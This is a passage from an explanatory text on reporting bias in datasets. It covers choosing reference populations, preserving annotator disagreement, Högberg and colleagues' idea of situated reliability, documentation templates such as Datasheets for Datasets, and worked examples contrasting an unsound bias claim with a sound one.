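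The approaches conflict over what to do next. A developer who finds too few dark-skinned faces in a police system's data will want to collect more, while a critic who thinks the police shouldn't have the system will want the developer to stop. Reporting only the gap favours collecting more, because it makes the shortage look like the whole problem. The approaches also conflict over disagreement among annotators. Someone trying to reduce bias may tighten the instructions until everyone agrees, but Miceli (2022), in *Whose Truth?*, a dissertation based on fieldwork at data-labelling firms in Argentina and Bulgaria, argues that documentation should preserve the workers' dissent. An analyst can partly satisfy both by recording the original disagreement before enforcing a rule.

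### What to put in a report

A report on data bias should name the purpose, the target population, the reference, the category scheme and the source of the labels. If any of these is missing, a reader can't tell what the gap means. The report should also say how people or items got into the data, and in which places and languages. For example, Marquette Law School states that it ran its poll on the web, in English only, from 24 July to 1 August 2024, so a reader can infer that the poll missed people who don't read English.

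When more than one reference is defensible, the report should give results under each. The developer might do so like this:

| Target and reference | Gap for people of 65 and over | Estimated "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| All adults (census: 30%, 50%, 20%) | −10 points | 62% |
| Internet users (national survey: 35%, 50%, 15%) | −5 points | 64% |
| Current customers (company records: 45%, 45%, 10%) | 0 points | 67% |

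The developer should then say which conclusions change. Older people are under-represented relative to adults and internet users, but not relative to customers. If the company planned to launch the feature once 65% of people wanted it, the decision depends on whether "people" means customers or the public. The conclusion that most people would say "yes" holds under all three references, but it still assumes that selection within age groups is mild. If people who would say "yes" were more than about 1.7 times as likely to join the sample, most adults would say "no". The report should include that figure so that readers can judge whether such a difference is plausible.

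Högberg and colleagues recommend a similar comparison for labels, in which researchers construct several ground truths for the same problem and test the model against each. This is part of what they call *situated reliability*, the idea that a dataset or model is reliable only in a given context. They stress that situated reliability isn't a number. A model can be reliable on pictures from one hospital's scanner and unreliable on pictures from another's, and a single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference.

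Högberg and colleagues cite a study of MRI scans in which undocumented processing had made the images in public datasets artificially easy for a model, whose performance fell by 47% on newly collected data. In another case, researchers rebuilt the ImageNet test set from the same kind of source and found that how they sampled the pictures could greatly change a model's accuracy. Högberg and colleagues concede that testing against several ground truths takes more work, but reply that overestimating a model's performance also does harm. The extra work is easier to justify for a diagnostic program than for one that sorts holiday photographs.

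Existing documentation templates already cover part of this. The best known, Datasheets for Datasets, includes questions about a dataset's purpose, how its makers collected it, what uses they would advise against, and whether it identifies subpopulations, for example by race, age or gender. Högberg and colleagues would add questions about how other choices could have changed the results and what conditions a new setting must meet before anyone uses the data there.

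Miceli and colleagues point out that a list of racial categories doesn't tell readers how annotators decided who belonged in which. They also want to document who ordered the data and what instructions the workers received. These details are hard to get, because clients often treat them as company secrets and workers may fear losing their jobs if they raise doubts. An auditor who can't get them should say so, since readers might otherwise assume the labels had passed a check.

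### One unsound claim and one sound one

Suppose a report on the voice data contains this sentence:

> The dataset is biased against older people, because only 10% of the speakers are over 65.

The word "only" implies a reference, but the writer doesn't name one. There is no gap relative to the company's customers. "Against" suggests that the software treats older people worse, which nobody has tested. A reader who disagreed would not know whether to dispute the count, the target or the harm.

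A sound version is longer:

> For software meant for all adults in this country, the data under-represent people aged 65 and over. They make up 10% of the 1,000 speakers, based on self-reported age, and 20% of adults in the latest census.

This sentence names the purpose, the target, the reference and the source of the ages. It could still be wrong, for instance if the census had badly overcounted older people, but a reader knows what to check. The writer doesn't claim that the software works worse for older people. To find out, the developer would have to test it on enough older speakers and compare the error rates.
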